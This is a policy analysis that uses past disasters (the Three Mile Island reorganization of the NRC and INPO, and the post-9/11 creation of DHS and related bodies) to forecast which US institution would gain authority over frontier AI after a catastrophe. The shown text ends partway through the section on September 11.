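# What Three Mile Island, 9/11 and Deepwater Horizon suggest about who would control frontier AI after a disaster

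## The question and how past disasters can help answer it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In the United States, responsibility for it is divided among many offices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verma, Salha and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from leadership fellows at Dartmouth College, describes federal agencies that each oversee one sector, inconsistent state laws, and no common way to decide when a system is safe to deploy. It recommends a new federal agency to do that job.

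Reforms of this kind can also come out of a crisis. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) studies how industrialized democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. In its account, a crisis reveals new evidence or changes how people judge what they already knew, and reforms meant to prevent a repeat follow. AI may follow this pattern, and the incidents of 2026 have already drawn responses from the US government.

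If an AI system caused a disaster, or gave someone the means to cause one, which United States body would end up with authority over frontier AI? Authority here means the legal power to demand information from AI companies, inspect or test their models, delay or forbid a release, and punish violations. A body can have some of these powers without the others.

A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, compared a possible AI disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It focused on the risk of a public backlash that would stall the technology. The same history also provides evidence about who ends up in charge after a disaster.

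### Forecasting from a reference class

One way to answer the question is to study the particulars of Washington today, such as which agency already employs people who can test a model, which senators have a bill ready, and what the president has said he wants. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called reasoning from the particulars of a case the "inside view". A forecaster who takes the outside view sets the particulars aside and looks at how similar past cases ended.

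*Inside Outside View*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, describes someone with a project due in thirty days. She thinks she can do a fifth of the work each day, so she expects to finish in five days. Then she remembers that she has finished every earlier project just before its deadline, so she should expect to need all thirty. Her earlier projects are the reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can guide a forecast. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that ended in a given way. In this example, the base rate for finishing just before the deadline is 100%.

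Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that decision makers tend strongly to treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts over-optimistic. Their argument concerns people who hope their own plans will work, not people forecasting what Congress would do after a catastrophe, but treating the case as unique is also a real risk with a technology as new as AI. *From Nobel Prize to project management* records that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use reference classes in addition to their traditional methods. The same approach suits a political forecast, which can start from the base rate and then adjust for what is particular to the case.

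One starting point for judging whether two disasters belong in the same class is the focusing event, political scientists' term for a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda. The idea goes back to John Kingdon, who argued that a problem usually needs such a push before officials attend to it. Birkland (1998) tested the idea on natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. Most of the events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilize, often to widen the issue or to contain it.

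This evidence is about attention, which is only the first step toward changing the law. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later survey of the research, describes focusing events as opening a "window of opportunity" for policy change, but cautions that their effects vary over time and between fields. An AI disaster would be a focusing event, so Washington would probably talk about AI a great deal. Forecasting which office would gain from that attention requires looking at the lasting changes that followed past focusing events.

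One persistent difficulty is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Suppose the person with the deadline has finished twenty projects. The sixteen she did alone ran to the deadline, and the four she did with a colleague ended early. Her new project has a colleague on it. The base rate for running to the deadline is 80% if all twenty projects count and zero if only the shared ones do, and she can't settle which class to use by arithmetic. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability, including the one that treats it as a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. A forecaster who relies on judgment instead of a tally therefore still faces it.

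An AI disaster could fit several classes. If a fault in a company's model caused the harm, the disaster would look like an industrial accident. If a hostile group used the model as a weapon, it would look like a security failure, and the precedents would come from counterterrorism. It could also resemble a financial crisis, in which the damage spreads through systems that many firms share. The classification matters because an accident at a licensed plant and an attack by an enemy involve different congressional committees and agencies.

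Another drawback of a narrow class is its small size. With four cases, reclassifying one moves a base rate by 25 percentage points. A broad class has more cases, but they resemble the new event less. The reasonable approach is to study a few disasters closely enough to see why each ended as it did, then check the result against a larger, rougher sample.

This report looks closely at four American disasters: the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania; the attacks of September 11, 2001; the 2008 financial crisis; and the April 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven workers and sent oil into the Gulf of Mexico for three months. Balleisen and colleagues compare three of the same fields: nuclear power, finance and offshore oil. September 11 adds a deliberate attack, and an AI disaster might also be one.

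### Five ways a disaster can end

The government responses to crises described in *Policy Shock* range from gestures that mask inaction to tighter standards and reorganized institutions. Five outcomes are enough to describe who holds authority afterwards, which is a narrower question.

An independent regulator is an agency led by a board or a fixed-term head whom the president has traditionally been unable to dismiss at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has the classic form, with five commissioners who serve seven-year terms and a law under which the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Some campaigners want a new independent regulator for AI. ControlAI, an advocacy group, has proposed one outside the Department of Commerce with power to set and enforce security and safety standards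 for frontier models.

A new executive-branch body is a department, bureau or office whose head the president can remove at will. It may be as large as a cabinet department or as small as an office within one.

An empowered existing agency is one that was already there before the disaster and gained new powers, money or tasks as a result. This outcome is easy to miss because no new agency is created, but it can shift as much authority as founding a department.

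Companies can also regulate themselves through an industry self-regulator, a body that they set up and pay for and that inspects them. Its power depends on what its members have agreed to and on whether a government agency that can punish companies backs it.

The remaining possibility is no lasting change. Attention may fade before anyone acts, or the measures taken may leave authority where it was. Renaming an office also counts as no lasting change if the office keeps the same powers and the same superior.

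One disaster can produce several of these outcomes. Congress can found a department in one law and widen an old agency's powers in another, while the companies set up their own inspection body in the hope of avoiding something stricter. Base rates for the five outcomes can therefore add up to more than 100%, and two or three bodies may gain authority after the same disaster. The list excludes investigative commissions, which are temporary panels that explain a disaster and recommend changes. They may shape the outcome, but they have no lasting authority over the industry.

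### Legal instruments and the power they give

A government can reach some of these outcomes by more than one legal route. Four instruments matter:

- A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. The statute that creates an agency and sets out its powers is the agency's organic statute.
- An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, which must rest on the Constitution or on an existing statute.
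- A secretarial order is an instruction by which a department head rearranges bureaus inside the department without a new law.
- A reorganization plan was a presidential plan that took effect unless Congress objected, under a power that lapsed in 1984.

Reorganization plans were powerful because they took effect by default. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) explains that opponents had to act to stop a plan, whereas a bill dies if its supporters cannot pass it.

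Howell and Lewis (2002) found in *Agencies by Presidential Design* that Congress passed statutes to create fewer than half of the 425 federal agencies established between 1946 and 1995.

| Instrument | Agencies, 1946–1995 | Share with fixed terms for political appointees | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | about a third | 17.6 |
| Executive order | 43 | none | 8.8 |
| Secretarial order | 172 | none | 12.1 |
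| Reorganization plan | 30 | 10% | 18.6 |

Howell and Lewis measured agency lifespans only up to 1997, when many of the agencies were still running, so the averages are useful only for comparison. Agencies created by statute also tended to be larger and more prominent, which may explain some of their longevity. The figures on fixed terms are more reliable. When presidents or their department heads created an agency by order, they never gave its political appointees fixed terms that could keep them in office after the president wanted them gone.

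That difference affects who can appoint and dismiss the person in charge. If the president can fire the head of an AI regulator at any time, a company with friends in the White House could get around an unwelcome decision, and a president could use the regulator against a company he dislikes. If he cannot, voters have less control over a powerful official. Disputes over an agency's structure are often about policy. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, Lewis describes politicians using the structure of agencies to protect their own policies from their successors.

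The law on this point changed in 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal. The case concerned a commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed without alleging misconduct. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is the exception, because the Court left its governors' protection in place the same day. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies the ruling exposes.

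Independent regulators still have other distinguishing features. Most have several members, whom the Senate must confirm, and the president's party can hold only a bare majority of seats. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that the agency could not act without a vote from the other party. The Congressional Research Service notes that such an agency might act slowly or not at all. Without such a rule, a balanced board offers little protection, because a president who can dismiss the minority members can leave their seats empty.

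The public can also see more of the work of some bodies than of others. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments on them, but exempts military and foreign-affairs functions. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most multi-member commissions to meet in public, with exceptions, but a bureau under a single head need not. An intelligence agency does most of its work in secret, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover private industry bodies. If an intelligence agency or a private industry body had authority over frontier AI, the public might know little about which models had failed a test, or why.

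The last difference is who can undo the arrangement. Only Congress can repeal a statute. A president can withdraw a predecessor's executive order with a signature and may abolish an office that a president created, though the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority* stresses that he may not reorganize the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service explains that department heads also have some freedom to rearrange their own bureaus, as long as they follow the governing statutes and any conditions Congress has put on the money.

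Congress can also undo what a president has built, since it can eventually close an agency by denying it funds. But a new agency may be hard to close once it has staff and supporters. Howell and Lewis give the example of the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad. Congressional Republicans had rejected the idea before President Kennedy created the agency by executive order. By the time Congress moved to establish it in law, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and Congress had little choice but to keep funding it.

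## After Three Mile Island: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept and changed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, calls it the worst commercial nuclear accident in US history, though it had only very minor effects on the health of people nearby.

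Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* recounts that supporters and critics of the industry came to agree that separate agencies should do the two jobs. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to a new independent agency with five members, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC was therefore responsible for nuclear safety when the accident happened, and much of the argument afterwards was about whether to keep it.

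### The proposal to abolish the commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported on October 30 with 44 recommendations. The first was to replace the five-member NRC with a new agency under a single administrator.

Its reasons concerned management more than legal powers. *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a White House fact sheet, summarizes them. The NRC's chairman and commissioners did not know how their responsibilities were divided, so the agency's offices worked in isolation with little guidance. Staff could raise a safety problem without anyone having to resolve it. The agency also put most of its effort into licensing plants and too little into monitoring them once they were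 running.

*Commission Recommendations*, a chapter of the Kemeny report, proposed that the president choose the administrator from outside the NRC, with the Senate's consent, for a long term that did not coincide with the president's. The president could still dismiss the administrator whenever he thought it necessary. The Kemeny Commission called the proposed agency independent, but by the usual test, whether the president can freely remove its head, it would have been an executive-branch agency.

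The report also recommended two outside checks. It called for a new committee of up to 15 people, including state governors and members of the public, to report on nuclear safety at least once a year. It also recommended strengthening the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an existing panel of part-time experts, and giving it the right to intervene in licensing hearings and to start the process of making a safety rule.

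### Why Carter kept it

Carter answered on December 7, 1979, in a statement and a fact sheet (enclosed with Denton, 1980). He accepted the spirit of all 44 recommendations but turned down the first. He wanted to keep a commission because several members bring a diversity of views to a decision and an independent body has some protection from political intervention. He also thought a commission needed less outside supervision than a single administrator, so he replaced the proposed 15-member committee with a smaller advisory one.

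Carter had other reasons to avoid a long upheaval. The crisis in Iran had shown how risky it was to depend on imported oil, and he wanted new reactors. The NRC had paused licensing while it tightened its safety rules, and he urged it to finish within six months. He could also strengthen the chairman with a reorganization plan, but the law did not let a president use one to abolish an independent regulator, so the Kemeny proposal would have needed a statute.

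### Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980

Carter sent the plan to Congress on March 27, 1980. It dealt with a contradiction in the law, which named the chairman as the agency's principal executive officer but gave every commissioner equal authority in all decisions and actions. In practice the five commissioners managed the NRC together, and no official reported to the chairman. An outside study funded by the NRC described office directors running "independent fiefdoms".

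The plan left the commissioners the decisions that Carter thought benefited from discussion: general policy, rules, and rulings on individual cases such as contested licenses. It moved everything else to the chairman. If it was unclear whether a matter counted as policy, the commissioners could decide by majority vote.

After hearings on the changes, Carter sent Congress amendments on May 5, 1980, that returned part of the power over appointments to the commissioners (Carter, 1980, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress*).

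| Matter | Before 1980 | Plan of March 1980 | After the May amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, rules and rulings on cases | Commissioners, by majority | No change | No change |
| Emergency at a plant | All commissioners together | Chairman alone, within policies the commissioners set | No change |
| Executive Director for Operations, who runs the staff | Commissioners choose | Chairman chooses and supervises | Chairman proposes and supervises; commissioners approve |
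| Heads of research, standards, and inspection and enforcement | Commissioners choose | Chairman chooses | Chairman proposes; commissioners approve |
| Heads of reactor regulation and materials safety | Commissioners choose | Chairman proposes; commissioners approve | No change |
| Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Commissioners choose | Chairman proposes; commissioners approve | Any commissioner may propose; commissioners approve |

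The emergency power came most directly from the accident. The law had prevented the commissioners from delegating their authority in a crisis, so a governor who needed advice about an evacuation had to wait for them to agree. Under the plan, the chairman could give orders and advise the public, or hand the job to another commissioner, but had to report to the others afterwards. The plan also let any employee who thought the agency was neglecting a critical safety problem take it straight to the commissioners.

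Most of the NRC's commissioners opposed the March version. *Statement of John F. Ahearne* presents their objections, which Ahearne, the chairman, delivered on the commission's behalf while noting that he disagreed. The commissioners argued that a chairman in the minority could frustrate the majority, because he would control the staff who drafted and enforced policy. He could also decide how much the other members learned about the agency's work. They also feared for the NRC's independence. The president could appoint and remove the chairman, so a chairman loyal to the White House could give it hidden influence over nuclear regulation. They said a weakened commission with a powerful chairman would combine the worst features of both models.

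Ahearne had told the White House that he would have preferred a single administrator, as Kemeny's panel had proposed. He and the other commissioners all had a personal stake in the question, since he was among those who would have gained most from a stronger chairman and they stood to lose power.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had less at stake. In testimony summarized in *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), it judged that the NRC had been complacent in its first five years and that the commissioners had neither controlled policy nor defined their own role. It favored a stronger chairman for daily operations but thought a commission was better at deciding policy. It also suggested that Carter meet the commissioners' concerns about senior appointments.

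The amendments gave the commissioners about half of what they had asked for. They had wanted approval over five more senior posts and got four. They had also asked Carter to remove the chairman's veto over appointments to the advisory committee and the licensing boards, and he removed it only for the advisory committee. The amendments required the chairman and the executive director to keep the commissioners "fully and currently informed". Carter did not grant their main request, to let a majority take up any matter of agency business, including matters the chairman normally handled. The amended plan took effect later in 1980.

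A reorganization plan could not create new powers over companies, so this one changed who ran the NRC but not its authority over reactors. The agency grew stronger in other ways. Carter asked Congress for an extra $49.2 million for it and ordered faster progress toward placing a resident federal inspector at every reactor site. Nilsen also lists a separate enforcement office among the later reforms. Three Mile Island is therefore one of the disasters that strengthened an existing agency, although the best-known reform was internal.

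### Emergency planning and FEMA

The accident also exposed poor planning outside the plant. The Bulwark's *DOGE Targeting Nuclear Safety Brings Back Memories of Three Mile Island*, a reporter's recollection, quotes a television broadcast from the third day. By then, officials had advised some residents to leave and others to stay indoors, and callers had jammed the telephone lines.

Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), an executive-branch agency, the lead role in emergencies outside plant grounds. FEMA opened days after the accident began, but it was part of a reorganization that Carter had started in 1978, before the accident. He told the agency to review, by June 1980, the emergency plans of every state with an operating reactor, and he asked Congress for $8.9 million to help pay for the work.

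The NRC kept the power to penalize a plant for inadequate emergency plans. Ahearne pointed out to the White House in February 1980 that the law still made the NRC responsible for emergency plans that affected licensing. The commission was then proposing rules that would tie a plant's license to NRC approval of state and local plans, and could lead to a shutdown if the plans were not approved. Under the arrangement that followed, FEMA judges whether the plans for the area outside the plant are adequate, and the NRC decides how that judgment affects the license.

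This gave local governments unexpected influence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, was complete by the mid-1980s, but Suffolk County refused to take part in planning an evacuation it thought could not work. The plant never entered commercial service.

### The industry's own inspectors

Carter also told the utilities to organize themselves to write better safety standards and to train and examine their operators. They had already begun to do so, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry self-regulator. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it.

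INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some of its members come from other utilities, so an inspector may be a shift manager from another plant. The team spends about two weeks on site, watches operators and maintenance crews at work, and compares what it sees with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It also accredits training programs, and in 1985 the NRC chose to rely on that accreditation instead of writing detailed training rules.

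INPO can't fine a company or close a plant. It has three other sources of pressure:

- **Peers.** INPO shares the results with the heads of the other utilities, and a chief executive whose plant has a poor grade has to face them.
- **Insurance.** Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
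- **The NRC.** A company that ignores INPO risks attention from a regulator that can shut it down.

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the sociologist Joseph Rees explained why competitors accept this. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, so each company has an interest in how well the weakest one performs.

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed how much INPO depends on the government to give its criticism force. INPO had rightly criticized the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner hard to change its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

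The evidence that INPO improved safety is encouraging, but INPO's effect is hard to separate from other causes. In 1980 a typical US reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over the same period the NRC put inspectors on site, operators gained experience, and owners learned that reliable plants earned more money. All US plants belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. INPO also missed things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC stopping it.

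INPO keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold from the public copies that INPO had given it voluntarily.

### The commission since 2025

The White House's relationship with the NRC changed in 2025, more than four decades after the accident. In February President Trump ordered independent regulators to send their major rules to the White House for review before issuing them. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. According to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of independence and was the first NRC commissioner fired by a president.

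ProPublica also reviewed records of a meeting that summer at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." That may have been bravado, but *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the administration had moved some of the commission's authority to the Energy Department. Three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of that department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction.

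On January 8, 2026, Trump replaced the chairman with Ho Nieh, who had joined the commission in December. The commissioners of 1980 had warned that a president would not need to control all five members if he could choose the chairman, who ran the staff. Staff turnover made the change larger. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* lists the executive director for operations and the general counsel among those who left in 2025.

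Nieh rejects the charge that the agency has lost its independence. In April he told Congress that the NRC was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). In June he said that the agency agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety, and summed up his position as "Independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem. The commissioners' complaints in 1980 support the first claim, but those complaints were about influence through the chairman, whereas the 2025 orders added direct White House review of rules.

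Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to adopt Kemeny's idea of a single administrator. In mid-2025 City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, urged him and Congress to abolish the NRC and put one administrator under the energy secretary. It cited the Kemeny report and Bruce Babbitt, the Arizona governor who had sat on Kemeny's commission and called the NRC "a headless agency". But Kemeny's administrator would have run a separate agency with a stronger expert committee and a new public oversight body, while City Journal's would answer to the department that promotes nuclear power, much like the arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

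Congress has not abolished the commission, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president who wants to control it has less need for abolition. *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated*, a law-firm analysis in National Law Review (2026), notes that a president who can dismiss regulators at will can also enforce White House review of their rules by removing an agency head who refuses it.

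The effects on safety are less clear. The NRC's workforce fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece defending the changes. Most of those who left retired or resigned, and most of the outsiders and officials whom GAO interviewed were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure safety. The piece also cites a construction permit for a new type of small reactor that took 14 months instead of the 36 estimated earlier. But a faster permit doesn't show that safety was maintained, and GAO thought it too soon to judge whether the new procedures had made up for the lost staff.

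The NRC may also cut inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes a staff proposal to reduce direct inspection hours at a plant by 38% and security inspection hours by about half. Nilsen reports that such cuts would leave more of the checking to the companies. That would make INPO's role more important, but INPO has worked best with a strong regulator behind it. Center on Global Energy Policy's *the importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator roundtable summary* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting where experts suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator.

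By early December 2026 the NRC still had its own statute and commission, and it was rewriting its rules quickly. It had let companies reuse safety data from Energy Department and military projects, though FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency said it would still review each application independently. New procedures with strict deadlines for contested hearings applied to cases announced on or after December 3, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

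The commission had also moved to narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published on November 17 would end the committee's regular reviews of safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. Kemeny's panel had wanted the committee to have more power over rules. The rule was due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received significant objections by December 17.

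## After September 11: the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director

After Three Mile Island, Washington kept the regulator it had and finished the main changes to it within two years. The al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, led to more than three years of reorganization and several new bodies, all in the executive branch.

| New body | Instrument | Date | Time since the attacks |
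|---|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Homeland Security | Executive order | October 8, 2001 | 27 days |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Statute | November 19, 2001 | 10 weeks |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Statute | November 25, 2002 | 14 months |
| National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | Executive order, then statute | August 27, 2004 | 35 months |
| Director of National Intelligence | Statute | December 17, 2004 | 39 months |

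### A White House office without power

President George W. Bush announced the Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks and chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it. *Executive Order 13228* (2001) directed the office to develop and coordinate a national strategy against terrorist attacks.

Ridge had access to the president but little authority of his own. Relyea (2003), in *Homeland Security*, compares Ridge's office with the Office of War Mobilization, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1943, also by executive order. Roosevelt's director could issue directives that federal agencies were required to carry out. Ridge could coordinate agencies and review their budgets, but he would have had to ask the president to overrule an agency that refused to cooperate. He does not appear to have tried to change any agency's budget.

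Ridge's position soon proved weak. When his aides proposed a single agency for border security in late December 2001, the opponents included five cabinet departments. The Pentagon later suspended air patrols over New York without consulting him. A Defense Department official explained, "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions."

Ridge also quarreled with Congress. As a presidential adviser he had not needed Senate confirmation, and the White House did not want him to testify before committees. He turned down formal requests from the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee. After he also refused a House subcommittee, its members threatened the funding of the president's staff, and Ridge offered an informal meeting instead.

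Congress acted faster on airport screening, where the failure was easier to see. Before the attacks, airlines hired private firms to screen passengers under rules set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Senate voted 100 to 0 to make the screeners federal employees, while House Republican leaders preferred private firms under federal supervision. The final law followed the Senate on most points. It created the TSA within the Department of Transportation and ended the FAA's security role.

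The law gave the TSA administrator a five-year term but did not expressly protect the administrator from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed David Pekoske less than three years into Pekoske's second term as administrator. A fixed term alone therefore did little to make the agency independent.

### Why the White House changed its mind

Three days after Bush signed the order creating Ridge's office, Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a department of homeland security. The White House resisted for eight months. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, it argued that Ridge could respond to terrorism more efficiently from inside the White House, where he could bypass both the bureaucracy and Congress. Mitch Daniels, the president's budget director, said that if Ridge answered to Congress,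 the war on terrorism would be run "by a committee of 535 people".

By the spring of 2002 officials privately found the arrangement "unworkable" because Ridge had no clear authority over the agencies, according to California Healthline's *Bush Outlines Proposal for Cabinet-Level Department of Homeland Security*, a digest of newspaper reports. Daniels told Lieberman's committee on April 11 that the president might come to support a department. On April 23 a secret group began to draft a plan. Its main members were Daniels, Ridge, the White House chief of staff and the White House counsel. Lieberman's committee approved his own bill in May, and Bush announced the administration's version on June 6.

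Bush presented the change as a second stage of the same policy. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Report 107-175* quotes him as saying that he had appointed Ridge because the government needed to move quickly after the attacks. The White House release that day, *President to Propose Department of Homeland Security* (2002), argued that no single agency had homeland security as its main mission, which had also been true in October.

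The timing suggests other motives as well. On the day of Bush's announcement, an FBI agent, Coleen Rowley, testified to the Senate about missed warnings. The Nation's *Bush's New Dept*, a critical commentary from the time, noted that he had been struggling with questions about September 11. Congress might also have created a department without him, and by joining the effort he could still decide what went into it.

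Bush used that opportunity to propose a much larger department than Lieberman had. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2003) shows that his bill would have moved about two dozen main components into the department, roughly three times as many as Lieberman's. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Lieberman Welcomes Ridge To Hearing On Homeland Security Department* (2002) claimed that the administration's plan closely tracked the senator's, and the two did share a core of divisions for border security, emergency response and infrastructure protection.

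Several House committees tried to keep agencies out of the new department. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wanted the Coast Guard and FEMA to stay where they were, the Judiciary Committee wanted to move only the enforcement side of the immigration service, and the Ways and Means Committee wanted the Treasury to keep the customs service's power to collect revenue. Each committee was defending an agency or function that it oversaw. House leaders had planned for this by giving the final draft to a select committee, chaired by Majority Leader Dick Armey, that could ignore the other committees' advice. The select committee kept most of the structure the president had proposed, and the House passed the bill on July 26 by 295 votes to 132.

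The Senate, which Democrats controlled, took longer. The main dispute was over the department's employees. Bush wanted more freedom to manage them, while Democrats wanted to preserve their civil service protections and bargaining rights. Republicans won control of the Senate in the November elections, and both chambers passed a compromise within two weeks of returning. The Congressional Research Service concluded that Bush had largely obtained what he wanted. He also avoided a White House counterterrorism office with a Senate-confirmed head, after senators voted to remove it from Lieberman's bill.

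Congress put the department on the agenda, but the president, who had earlier opposed it, decided most of its contents. A president's stated dislike of a new AI agency would therefore be weak evidence that he would not design one in a future crisis.

### What moved and what stayed out

The new department combined 22 agencies and programs. White House figures from its early days put it at 179,241 employees and $28.2 billion in spending for 2003. Bush's original proposal listed nearly 170,000 employees and a $37.4 billion budget, according to PBS NewsHour's *Mr. Bush Calls for Major U.S. Security Reorganization* (2002).

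Most of the department's staff came from four agencies. The Coast Guard had about 43,000 people, and a Fox News breakdown of the 2003 budget request lists about 41,300 for the TSA, 39,500 for immigration enforcement and 21,700 for the customs service. The department also took in FEMA, the Secret Service and smaller units such as an animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. The TSA had been in the Department of Transportation for only fifteen months before it moved.

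The FBI and the CIA stayed out of the new department, although the worst failures before September 11 had involved them. The CIA had known that two of the future hijackers might be in the United States and did not alert the FBI in time. Bush's plan moved only two small FBI units into the department, one that helped local officials prepare for attacks and another that worked on threats to infrastructure.

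The administration had legal reasons for leaving the CIA and the FBI out of the new department. The National Security Act of 1947 bars the CIA from police work and internal security, so putting it in a domestic security department would have raised objections about spying on Americans. The FBI investigates crimes under the attorney general, and its director had announced his own reorganization around counterterrorism a week before Bush's speech. The White House intended the department to use intelligence that the two agencies collected.

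Politics probably mattered too. The attorney general and the head of the CIA had more influence with the president than the officials who ran the customs service or FEMA, so moving their agencies into the department would have meant a larger fight. Even the department's role in analyzing intelligence soon shrank. In January 2003 Bush announced a separate center to combine information about terrorist threats and placed it under the head of the CIA.

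The Commerce Department also kept the Computer Security Division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that writes technical standards. Bush's bill would have moved the division to the Department of Homeland Security, but the House removed the transfer from the bill.

### Whether the merger was meant to weaken older duties

Many of the agencies that moved into the department did work unrelated to terrorism. The Coast Guard rescued boaters, enforced fishing laws and responded to oil spills, and FEMA dealt mostly with storms and floods. Some legal scholars call these older responsibilities "legacy mandates".

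*Crisis bureaucracy*, a 2006 law review article Cohen wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, argues that the administration used the merger to weaken them. It starts from the idea that politicians fight over the structure of agencies because structure affects how the law is applied. A crisis allows changes that interest groups and senior legislators would normally block. According to the article, Bush changed his mind partly to avoid losing a major legislative battle, but he chose such a large department mainly to advance domestic goals. He gave agencies new security duties without promising more money, so they had to take resources from their older work.

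Cohen and her co-authors think the White House's choices make little sense unless it wanted to affect the older duties, though they leave it to historians to decide how far Bush and his advisers planned the result. The White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had identified security risks in the merger. Legislators and employees understood at the time that the older duties would suffer. The White House also insisted that the department cost nothing extra, and considered adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA.

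There are other possible explanations. Republicans could more easily support a plan that cost nothing extra, and a very large plan made a stronger announcement. The Heritage Foundation's *The President's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security* counted the unchanged budget in the plan's favor and predicted that fewer agencies would share each security task.

The Coast Guard provides the best test of the effect, whatever the motive. Cuéllar (2007), in *Running Aground*, reports that Coast Guard ships, boats and aircraft spent far fewer hours on some of the service's older work. Between April 2002 and March 2003, they spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life than in the previous reporting period, 43% fewer on marine safety and 64% fewer on environmental protection. Spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in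 2005.

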